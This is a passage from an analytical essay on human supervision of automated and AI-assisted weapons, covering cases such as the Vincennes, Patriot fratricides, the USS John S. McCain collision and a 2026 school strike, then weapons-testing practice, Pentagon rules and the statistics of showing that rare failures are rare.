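When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew got the plane's altitude wrong even though the ship's computer had it right, so the accident was not a simple case of automation bias. A program that compared successive altitudes and displayed "climbing" in large letters might have saved the airliner. Human supervision protects against machine errors, but it also adds the errors people make when they read, remember and pass on the machine's output.

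### The Patriot crews

In 2003, by contrast, the Patriot software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew accepted the classification. The US Army Research Laboratory then began the Patriot Vigilance Project to examine whether operators were disciplined and alert enough.

After looking at 20 years of Patriot's development, the researchers reached a different diagnosis and warned against blaming operators too much. Engineers had added automatic modes that worked in ordinary conditions and had left crews to step in when conditions were extreme. Nobody tested whether crews could do this until development was nearly over. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, and his colleague Anna Mares traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

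Hawley's user tests showed that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that, as he told Ding, "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

Supervising such a system is hard because the crew spends most of its time waiting. An operator who watches a screen for eight hours a day, 200 days a year, watches for 1,600 hours a year. If the system wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft once in 2,000 hours, she could easily go a year without seeing an error, and then have one minute to recognise the first one. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley criticised training that taught crews routine drills but gave them little practice in judging when the automation might be wrong.

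Hawley's explanation is convincing because it draws on decades of work with Patriot crews and because operational tests had revealed the danger of misidentification before the war. But he does not say how many of the errors a better-trained crew would catch. To find out, the Army would have to run crews with different training through the same simulated engagements, with both right and wrong classifications.

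### The steering controls of USS John S. McCain

The collision of USS John S. McCain with a tanker on 21 August 2017 shows that a crew can have formal control of a machine without knowing which of them is operating it. The ship's steering software did not use machine learning. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

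The destroyer was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both course and speed, so he ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. While transferring the speed control to the second sailor's station, the crew accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported that the ship had lost steering.

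The steering worked, but it was controlled from a station where nobody knew they had control. The crew then tried to slow down. The software could link the throttles for the ship's two propellers or control them separately, and at that moment they were separate. The second sailor slowed only the left propeller, so the ship turned left, towards the tanker's path. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the ships collided and 10 sailors died.

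The steering system was in a backup mode that let a sailor at one station take control from another station without the agreement of the sailor there. Some of the sailors on watch had come from a cruiser with different controls. The board named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause, because it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the backup mode as a contributing factor. The Navy later decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, whose position a sailor can see and feel.

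The McCain's crew had full authority to act and three minutes to do so, longer than a Patriot crew usually gets. They could not use that time or authority because the display did not clearly show who was steering. The accident began with a sensible act of supervision, when the captain saw that a sailor was overloaded and tried to help.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count.

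Within days, American investigators thought that US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Defense Secretary Hegseth then announced that a general from outside Central Command, which ran the operation, would investigate (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). By mid-October the Pentagon had still not published the results. Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give lawmakers the report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

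Unnamed officials involved in the investigation gave the fullest account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described an accumulation of small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

The evidence for outdated data is the strongest, because outsiders can check part of it. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the neighbouring military base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Anyone who compared such an image with the school's entry in the targeting database would have had good reason to question the entry.

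A UN fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different reason for the strike. It concluded that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts may be true, since a report of a commander seems more believable if a database lists the building as military. No public document reconciles the two. The mission also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which would rule out a guidance fault. The White House and the State Department reject the mission's report.

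The role of AI is much less certain. The officials said staff fed the site into Maven with other possible targets, and that the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. It is not clear why some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract covers.

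If the officials are right, the staff, like the students who stopped watching their gauges, took the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong. Palantir, which denies there is any evidence of a software fault, has since given Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These additions suggest that some users had been relying on a check that the software did not yet perform, or did not perform well enough, though they don't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned. No one has published what Maven displayed about the school or how it ranked the target, so it is unknown what part any learned component played.

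Human checks failed to stop the strike, but it is not clear where they failed. The steps between intelligence and launch traditionally involve analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If six people each caught half of all errors independently, only 1.6 percent of errors (0.5⁶) would get past all of them. But if all six relied on the same database entry and none looked at a recent image, six approvals would catch no more errors than one.

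Civilian-harm specialists would have started from different information, because they map where civilians live and gather. Their reviews had become routine in recent years, though not mandatory. Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts. Even if commanders had asked for reviews, one specialist spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets hit on the first day would have needed about two weeks, working around the clock.

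The available evidence supports outdated data and inadequate checking as causes and makes over-reliance on Maven plausible, but it does not show how much each contributed. If Central Command recorded who opened the target's file, which images they viewed and for how long, investigators could use that record to better estimate each factor's role. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a separate intelligence review related to the strike. That review might have answered some of the same questions.

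### When review adds real protection

Defenders of human control can reply that people also prevent accidents. A Soviet officer doubted the false alarm of 1983, and American officials called off the boarding of a Chinese ship after examining a chatbot's claim more closely. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, near the Vincennes, was watching the same airliner and wrote in 1989 that he had judged it no threat.

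A list of accidents can make human supervision look less reliable than it is, because investigators write reports about failures and rarely about mistakes that somebody caught. If officers stopped 99 of every 100 mistaken attacks, the public record would still consist almost entirely of the attacks they failed to stop. Vincennes and Minab therefore can't show that supervisors usually fail, but the small number of known accidents doesn't show that they usually succeed either.

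In each case where supervision worked, a person had separate evidence and enough attention to spare for it. In June 1980, officers could compare the warning with satellites and radars that the faulty chip did not affect. Carlson had his own ship's equipment and crew, and his ship was not fighting the speedboats. Review offers real protection under those conditions, but much less when a reviewer sees only the machine's conclusion.

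Armed forces can measure how much protection human supervision provides by planting errors. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, which gives screeners practice with rare threats and records how many they catch. A targeting staff could do the same in exercises, with schools listed as barracks and friendly jets labelled as missiles. The exercise would have to run on a separate system, since test data in live computers caused the false alarm of November 1979. If the staff caught only 30 percent of the planted errors, its approval would provide little protection, and it could then test whether more time, better images or fewer targets helped.

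Software can also check the people and the data. A simple rule could block any target whose newest image is more than 30 days old until someone has looked at a recent one. Such a rule makes one specific check, so reviewers know what is left for them to check, which they would not know if they only expected the software to notice problems in general.

How much a review can achieve depends on how long the decision can safely wait. A building listed as a naval headquarters will usually still be there tomorrow. Delay would have reduced the surprise American planners wanted on the first day in Iran, but for most fixed targets an extra hour of checking does little harm. When a missile is one minute from a ship, a person asked to confirm the computer's judgement can add very little to it. In air defence, the human decisions that matter most come earlier, when officers choose how broadly the software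 defines a threat, when it may fire automatically and which areas friendly aircraft should avoid.

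## What military tests observe and what they leave out

When officers decide in advance how broadly an air-defence system should define a threat, they rely on what testers have learned about its behaviour. Testers can observe a system only under chosen conditions, from a folder of stored images to a mock battle, and must assume that it will behave the same way in war. American reviews of Aegis and Patriot, both largely rule-based, show how such assumptions fail, and testing learned components requires further assumptions.

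### From stored images to a mock battle

Suppose a company builds an automatic gun to protect air bases from small drones. A learned component identifies drones in camera images, and rule-based software aims the gun. Testers might examine the whole system in six stages, though real programmes often overlap, repeat or skip some of them.

| Stage | What testers measure | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
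| Held-out data | How many stored images the recogniser labels correctly | The images resemble what the gun's camera will see |
| Simulation | How often a computer model of the gun hits simulated drones | Simulated drones, weather and sensors behave like real ones |
| Real hardware with simulated inputs | Whether the gun's own computer copes with artificial camera and radar signals | The artificial signals leave out nothing important |
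| Developmental trial | Whether the gun meets its technical requirements on a test range | The requirements describe the right job |
| Operational trial | Whether ordinary soldiers can defend a base with it | The crew and the mock enemy resemble the real ones |
| Monitoring in service | Misses, faults and near misses in real use | Somebody notices them and records them |

Tests on held-out data are cheap and fast. One developer on Project Maven cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the same National Academies study for the Air Force that warned about freezing weather. But the study found that such evaluation tools checked a model's accuracy in isolation and did not yet show how the model affected the rest of a system. If the gun's recogniser takes half a second to label a drone flying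 at 30 metres per second, the drone has moved 15 metres by the time the gun aims, and an accuracy score would not reveal the delay.

Simulation lets testers try thousands of attacks overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. But 10,000 simulated hits on drones that fly straight are no evidence that a gun can hit drones that weave. Testers therefore have to compare the simulation with real shots. If it predicts the gun will hit 90 percent of drones at 500 metres, and the real gun hits 12 out of 20, the simulation is probably too optimistic at that distance, and perhaps at others.

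In the next stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the gun's real computer to a machine that generates artificial signals. This can expose faults that a simulation misses, such as a computer that handles three drones but falls behind when 40 arrive. But the signals contain only what somebody programmed. The ghost tracks that probably led to Lieutenant White's death in 2003 came from two radars interfering with each other, so a signal generator would have produced them only if its designers had already known about the interference.

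Developmental and operational trials both use the real weapon but test different things. The National Academies describe a developmental trial as checking whether a system meets its technical and contractual requirements, and an operational trial as checking whether representative crews can accomplish a mission with it under conditions close to combat. The Air Force traditionally kept the two apart, and a system that failed its developmental trial went back to the engineers instead of moving on to the operational trial. This works for an aircraft whose design has settled, but less well for a machine-learning component, because developers keep retraining it after it enters service.

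### What Patriot's testers could not stage

A Patriot battalion consists of several batteries under one command. To test one under realistic conditions, the Army would have to fly many missiles and friendly aircraft at once, which would be very expensive and, with live interceptors, dangerous. In *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, which covers Patriot's flight tests of 2004 and 2005, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) concluded that evaluating a whole battalion requires hardware-in-the-loop simulators, which can load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft".

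Each flight test involved one or two targets, and Patriot intercepted its targets in three of the five tests. In one of the other two, a battery fired two missiles at a target, then fired a third because it had received a false indication that a launch had failed. All three missed. The Army was still looking for the cause when the office wrote its report. A simulator might never have produced that false indication, so the Army needed simulators to test Patriot in crowded skies and live firings to find faults that nobody had thought to simulate.

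Simulators also need data from live firings. DOT&E's *Patriot* report for 2013 found that the Army lacked the data to validate its simulation of how one type of Patriot missile destroys a target. The office also called for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to check Patriot's models. In 2003, a Patriot crew had mistaken the British Tornado for this kind of missile. Better data on how such missiles fly could help engineers write narrower criteria for recognising them.

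The 2013 report also repeated, almost word for word, a 2005 recommendation to test Patriot during joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. The Army had satisfied 14 of 21 outstanding recommendations by then, but not this one. Live tests had therefore still not adequately covered the crowded conditions in which Patriot shot down two friendly jets.

Another open recommendation was to launch targets without warning, at any time within a long period. A crew that knows when a target will appear will be watching the screen at that time, so its reaction time is poor evidence of how quickly a crew would react in the sixth hour of an uneventful shift.

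The crew in the 2013 trial was unusually inexperienced because many of its skilled operators had moved to units about to deploy, which may have made the results worse than a typical unit's. But the test office had also found the training inadequate for complex engagements in the two previous trials, so the transfers explain only part of the problem.

The new software in that trial performed better than the previous version against some threats and worse against others. The details are classified. Testers will miss such new weaknesses if they try only the situations the update was meant to fix.

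### The 1988 review of Aegis and five other weapons

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it feared that the armed services were not testing weapons realistically. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined how well testing worked under the new office for six weapons: the Aegis air defences of a new class of destroyer, an Army scout helicopter, a reconnaissance drone, the Tomahawk cruise missile, an air-to-ground missile and a targeting pod for night flying. GAO published the review 23 days after USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, but its investigators had finished their fieldwork in March, so the disaster could not have influenced what people told them.

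GAO found significant problems with the stress the Aegis tests put on the equipment, the realism of the tactics and the portrayal of the enemy. It also found that the Navy's conclusions went beyond the evidence or needed more qualification. The specifics are classified, and the public summary describes most shortcomings without naming the weapon. It reports that some targets were slower, higher, hotter or less manoeuvrable than real ones. Some crews already knew the test range or received cues that removed surprise, which fits the earlier complaints that the Aegis tests were predictable.

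Predictable threats make a test easier and can remove the hardest part of the job. If a crew knows that all 20 approaching objects are targets, it can score 100 percent by firing at everything. If testers add 20 airliners, a crew that fires at everything shoots those down too. A trial without friendly or civilian aircraft can measure how quickly a crew fires, but not whether it knows when to hold fire, which is where the crew of the Vincennes failed.

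The Navy also had to test the new destroyers' air defences in the 1980s without a finished ship, because it did not commission the first one until 1991. GAO's *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983) found that the Navy had earlier commissioned its first Aegis cruiser before adequately completing operational tests of the combat system. Vincennes and Gettysburg belong to the same class as that cruiser, though Gettysburg carried much newer software in 2024.

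GAO found that four of the six weapons were tested with operators who were not typical. Usually the services had picked crews with unusual skill or experience, known as "golden crews". Contractors often maintained the equipment, although they would not be available in the field. In the drone's trial, a contractor's technician walked into the crew's area during a mission and gave them advice. The test office was monitoring the trial on site when this happened, and the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the contractor's involvement had broken the law.

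The tests' shortcomings mostly made the weapon look better than it was. If a weapon hits 60 percent of its targets in combat, and the test provides a skilled crew, slow targets and advance notice that each raise the hit rate by a tenth, it will hit about 80 percent in the test (0.6 × 1.1³ ≈ 0.80).

Bias also entered after the tests, when the results were scored and reported. Contractors helped classify failures, and some "operational mission failures" were reclassified as "essential maintenance actions", which did not count against the weapon. If a system fails in 10 of 100 missions and four of those failures are reclassified, its reported reliability rises from 90 to 94 percent without any repair. For four of the six weapons, the services reported that a requirement had been met when it had not. One report claimed "vast superiority" for a system that had been better in only two of five areas.

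GAO acknowledged that cost, time and safety make some of these limits unavoidable. A navy cannot fire live missiles at a manned ship to see how the crew performs. GAO also chose its six cases from only ten candidates and warned against applying the results to nuclear weapons or to systems at an earlier stage. The review is too old to show how good tests are today. But the 2013 Patriot report still recommended unannounced targets and representative crews, so at least two of the problems lasted another 25 years.

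### One flight over a snowy range

In January 2026 a small Swedish drone flew over a snow-covered test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. BAE Systems Bofors makes the drone, ALMA, and Scaleout Systems of Uppsala supplied the recognition software. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by to take over but did not need to.

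The flight shows that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence, from search to attack, using its onboard computer. It is very weak evidence that the drone would usually choose the right target. TechRadar does not report how many flights preceded this one, or whether any of the other objects was a decoy, a civilian vehicle or a friendly one. If the target was the only armoured vehicle on the range, the drone never had to tell it apart from a similar vehicle that it should not attack, which is the choice that would matter most near a village.

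The link to the drone also stayed on throughout. An autonomous drone is most useful when jamming cuts the link, and then no pilot can take over. Testers could have examined that condition safely by switching off the link and replacing the explosive with a marker. BAE did not mention the strike in its account of the three-day event, and no test report with numbers seems to be public.

Scaleout's demonstration showed what its product can do, as company demonstrations are meant to. Its limits do not mean that the software performs badly, but a commander deciding whether to use the drone would need a different kind of evidence, including flights where the right decision was to drop nothing.

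### Watching a system in service

The National Academies considered it certain that AI models in service would meet conditions missing from their training data, so they recommended that the Air Force test models continuously. Engineers would detect when a model performs worse than expected, collect the sensor data from those moments, retrain the model and test it again under both old and new conditions. Retesting under the old conditions matters because retraining can undo what the model learned earlier. If a gun's recogniser improves from 60 to 90 percent accuracy in snow but drops from 95 to 85 percent in rain, it would make more errors overall at a base with ten rainy days for each snowy one.

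The committee agreed with the Pentagon's test office that each substantial update to a weapon that can kill should go through a short operational test before it enters service. Part of the test could be run in a simulation, but the simulation would again need to be checked against real results.

Some driverless cars record the moments when the software and the human driver disagree, which gives engineers the most informative cases without storing every minute of driving. Armed forces would find this harder because units at the front often lack the bandwidth to send much data home, and many weapons destroy their own records when they hit. The missing records would probably also make the remaining data misleading. If an anti-drone gun ignores a drone that then flies away, nobody may ever learn of the miss, and if it shoots down a bird at night, soldiers may record it as a drone.

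Someone also has to monitor the system once it is in service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO report published on 14 October 2026, for which GAO surveyed one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project in service. Ten out of more than 300 projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when such plans may not exist yet. Engineers still have to decide early whether to build in a recorder, because a weapon without one cannot supply the data later.

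### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, whether or not they contain a learned component. It requires thorough checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. The tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. After a change to the system, testers must rerun earlier tests to check that its safety features still work.

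Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons, once before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against fast attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from this review, though not from testing. The exemption makes sense because these weapons have a limited, defensive job and often must act too fast for a human to decide. It would probably cover the hypothetical anti-drone gun. But it would probably also cover Patriot and Aegis, the two systems with the worst public record of shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake.

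How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on how the Pentagon classifies it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Some weapons could operate autonomously, but armed forces use them only semi-autonomously. An army could therefore change a weapon's category by changing an instruction to its crews. The code would stay the same, but tests in which a person approved every target would be poor evidence of how the weapon behaves without that approval.

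In a harder case from the article, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the directive lets the swarm hunt for them one by one. Testers who had used only intact formations would not know how the drones behave when the tanks have scattered.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. That deadline has passed, and neither document seems to have been published, though officials may have finished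 them and kept them internal.

The memorandum requires AI in national security to be both reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", so testers can create those conditions and count failures. Robustness is much harder to test because its definition includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", and nobody can list all of those. The memorandum also bars vendors from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the value of test results, which would describe only the old model if a company replaced it without telling users.

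In 2023, the National Academies reported that the test office had published no guidance on AI testing. An official from the office told them that the question "How much testing is enough?" had no settled answer. The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

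Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. They apply to all defence AI, not only weapons, and cover a system's whole life. They also make a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for its use of AI. Neither JSP 936 nor Directive 3000.09 sets a maximum failure rate, so officials must judge in each case whether the evidence is good enough.

General principles are hard to test, so *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends turning the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI into measurements that testers can carry out. It also recommends contracts that require companies to disclose which parts of a product use AI, so that testers do not overlook a learned component in a system that looks ordinary. Another recommendation is to revise the measures of success with operators during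 development, because a better technical score may not make a unit more effective. For the anti-drone gun, the share of images labelled correctly might matter less than how many drones get through in an attack.

### Fewer testers and faster fielding

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He said in a memo that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. With 46 people, the office returned to roughly its size in 1988, when GAO counted just over 40, but it now has to oversee tests of learned components and agents as well as ships and missiles. The armed services run most tests themselves, so the cut mainly reduced oversight, and overseers are the people best placed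 to notice when a test uses unusually skilled crews or generous scoring.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division has also shrunk. According to KJZZ, it had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three positions by February 2026.

The AI strategy of January 2026, with its board for waiving requirements, pushed in the same direction. But the board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires by law, including a report from the test office before a major weapon goes into full production. The legal requirements for testing smaller purchases and software updates are weaker.

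Hegseth applied similar thinking to defences against drones in a memo he signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials should reuse other organisations' test results and grant interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and they must sign an explanation if they refuse a request. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise any compromise of public or service members' safety. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued the corrected copy in November, so some details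 of the September version may have changed.

The case for fielding military AI quickly is serious. The Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026 shows how deadly a gap in a base's defences can be. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the Scud attack. The White House argues that rivals are developing autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight and that bureaucracy has kept good tools from American troops. In its revised targeting doctrine, quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon predicts that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

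A rough calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Let v be the number of lives that a new system would save per month, T the months that a test takes, p the chance that the system has a deadly fault, d the chance that the test finds it, and L the number of lives that the fault would otherwise cost. Testing first saves lives on balance if

p · d · L > v · T

Suppose the anti-drone gun would save one life a month at a base under regular attack, and a proper trial takes three months. Three people would then die because of the delay. If there is a 10 percent chance that the gun has a fault that would make it shoot down a transport aircraft with 50 people on board, and the trial has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault, the trial saves 2.5 lives on average, so fielding the gun at once is slightly better. At a base that nobody is attacking, the gun would save almost no lives during those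 three months, and the trial is clearly worth the wait.

The weak point of this calculation is p, the probability of a deadly fault, which nobody knows before the trial. An official under pressure to approve the gun can easily choose a low figure. The September memo seems to require a signed explanation for refusals but not for approvals, which would add to that pressure. A better rule would require an explanation for both.

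Commanders can often reduce the risk without delaying deployment. If they field the gun immediately but lock it whenever a friendly aircraft is within ten kilometres, they get most of its protection and avoid most of the danger to the transport. An interim approval is therefore reasonable when it comes with a specific restriction and an expiry date, but much less so when it only postpones the paperwork for a system that crews already use without limits.

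Reusing test results saves time when the conditions match. The September memo lets the services skip repeating a safety review unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This works well for a clear change, such as a new warhead. But moving a gun from a desert base to a snowy one could make its recogniser far less accurate without changing the gun itself, and an official who looks only for equipment changes would miss that risk.

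Some of the delay comes from slow approvals for radio frequencies and network connections, which the memo also seeks to speed up. Faster approvals would sacrifice little evidence about safety. Armed forces can also test faster. The test office's official told the National Academies that several missile-defence projects had done well because users, developers and testers worked together early and often. CNAS adds that safety rules written for crewed aircraft can be relaxed for uncrewed ones, since a crash is less likely to kill anyone.

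## Why tests cannot show that a failure is rare enough

A successful trial may not show how likely an anti-drone gun is to have a deadly fault. A gun that never fires at a friendly aircraft in 300 test engagements might still do so once in every 100. A weapon that meets thousands of friendly aircraft needs a much lower failure rate, meaning the probability of a specified failure per engagement. As the required rate falls, the number of test engagements needed to show it soon exceeds what any army can run.

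### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose the gun fails with probability p in each engagement, and the engagements are independent. It gets through one engagement without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean trials, statisticians look for the p that would make such a clean run only 5 percent likely:

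(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that testers can rule out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in a million |

(The first row uses the exact equation because the approximation works only for small p.) A single successful demonstration, like the Swedish drone's flight over a snowy range, therefore rules out only a failure rate close to 100%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, which would last almost six years at one trial a minute, day and night. If the gun fails once during the trials, testers need about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim.

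*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 percent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. This is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what engineers knew about the system before the test.

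### Patriot's millions of encounters

A system that fails once in a million opportunities can still fail several times in a war, because a war can produce millions of opportunities. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot fire units. The Defense Science Board concluded that the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units was "in the millions".

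Multiplying the two figures gives 2.46 million encounters, assuming that every unit observed every flight once. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists 54 batteries, which would make the product 2.2 million. Nobody knows the true number. Most flights probably stayed out of range of most units, but one radar could observe the same aircraft several times.

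Suppose there were three million, and that Patriot treated a friendly aircraft as a target once in a million encounters. The average number of accidents would be three, and

P(at least one accident) = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%

With 2.2 million encounters, the chance would still be 89 percent. The rate of one in a million is illustrative, not an estimate for Patriot. Dividing the two actual shootdowns by three million would not give an estimate either, because nobody counted the encounters. Conditions such as a failed transponder also made an accident far more likely on some flights than on others.

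A system that fails once in a million attempts will probably fail at least once in three million, so three million clean attempts are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. This is the zero-failure bound. To show before the war that accidents would be unlikely, the Army would have had to test the system in many more realistic encounters than the war produced. An average of 0.1 accidents in three million encounters requires a failure rate of one in 30 million, and the Army would have needed 90 million clean trials to show that.

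### The two results of 1993

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could avoid such enormous tests. Both concern software written by programmers, not machine learning.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long engineers would have to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They assumed a constant failure rate. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Ten thousand copies tested at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

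Testing can still take too long if engineers correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first correction and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

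Three teams can write separate versions of a program that then vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independent versions would have. Engineers who can't assume independence have to measure joint failures directly, which again takes an impossibly long test.

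The result has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing in Butler and Finelli's example would take only 1.3 years. This exception is hard to apply to a program that recommends whether to fire. Although the program makes few recommendations and a computer can simulate many, it reaches each one by processing a continuous stream of radar data, and testers must also establish the right answer in every simulated case.

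Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much a period without failures reveals about the future. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who at first considers every rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, and only a 9 percent chance of doing so for another 10,000.

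An observer who already thinks well of the software can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion depends mostly on what she believed before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to conclude from 1,000 hours without a failure that the software has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours. She can do so only if she already believed that the chance was about 46 percent.

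A good record on earlier projects rarely justifies such a belief. Suppose a company's development method has worked on all n projects so far, and an assessor knows nothing else about the method. On Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, the next product still has a one in ten chance of falling short, which is far too high when the requirement is one failure in a million.

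Neither paper proves that extremely reliable software cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. But people learned how reliable those exchanges were by using them, not by testing them beforehand.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) stands by the basic message of the 1993 paper but rejects the common belief that it set a fixed numerical limit. What testers can show depends on the system and on how many trials they can run. This matters for weapons because, according to the 1993 paper, military systems often have less demanding safety requirements than similar civilian ones, since a simple and conservative design may leave a crew more exposed to the enemy. If an army can accept one failure in 10,000 engagements, 30,000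 trials without a failure are enough, and a good simulator could run them in days.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

### Four assumptions that war breaks

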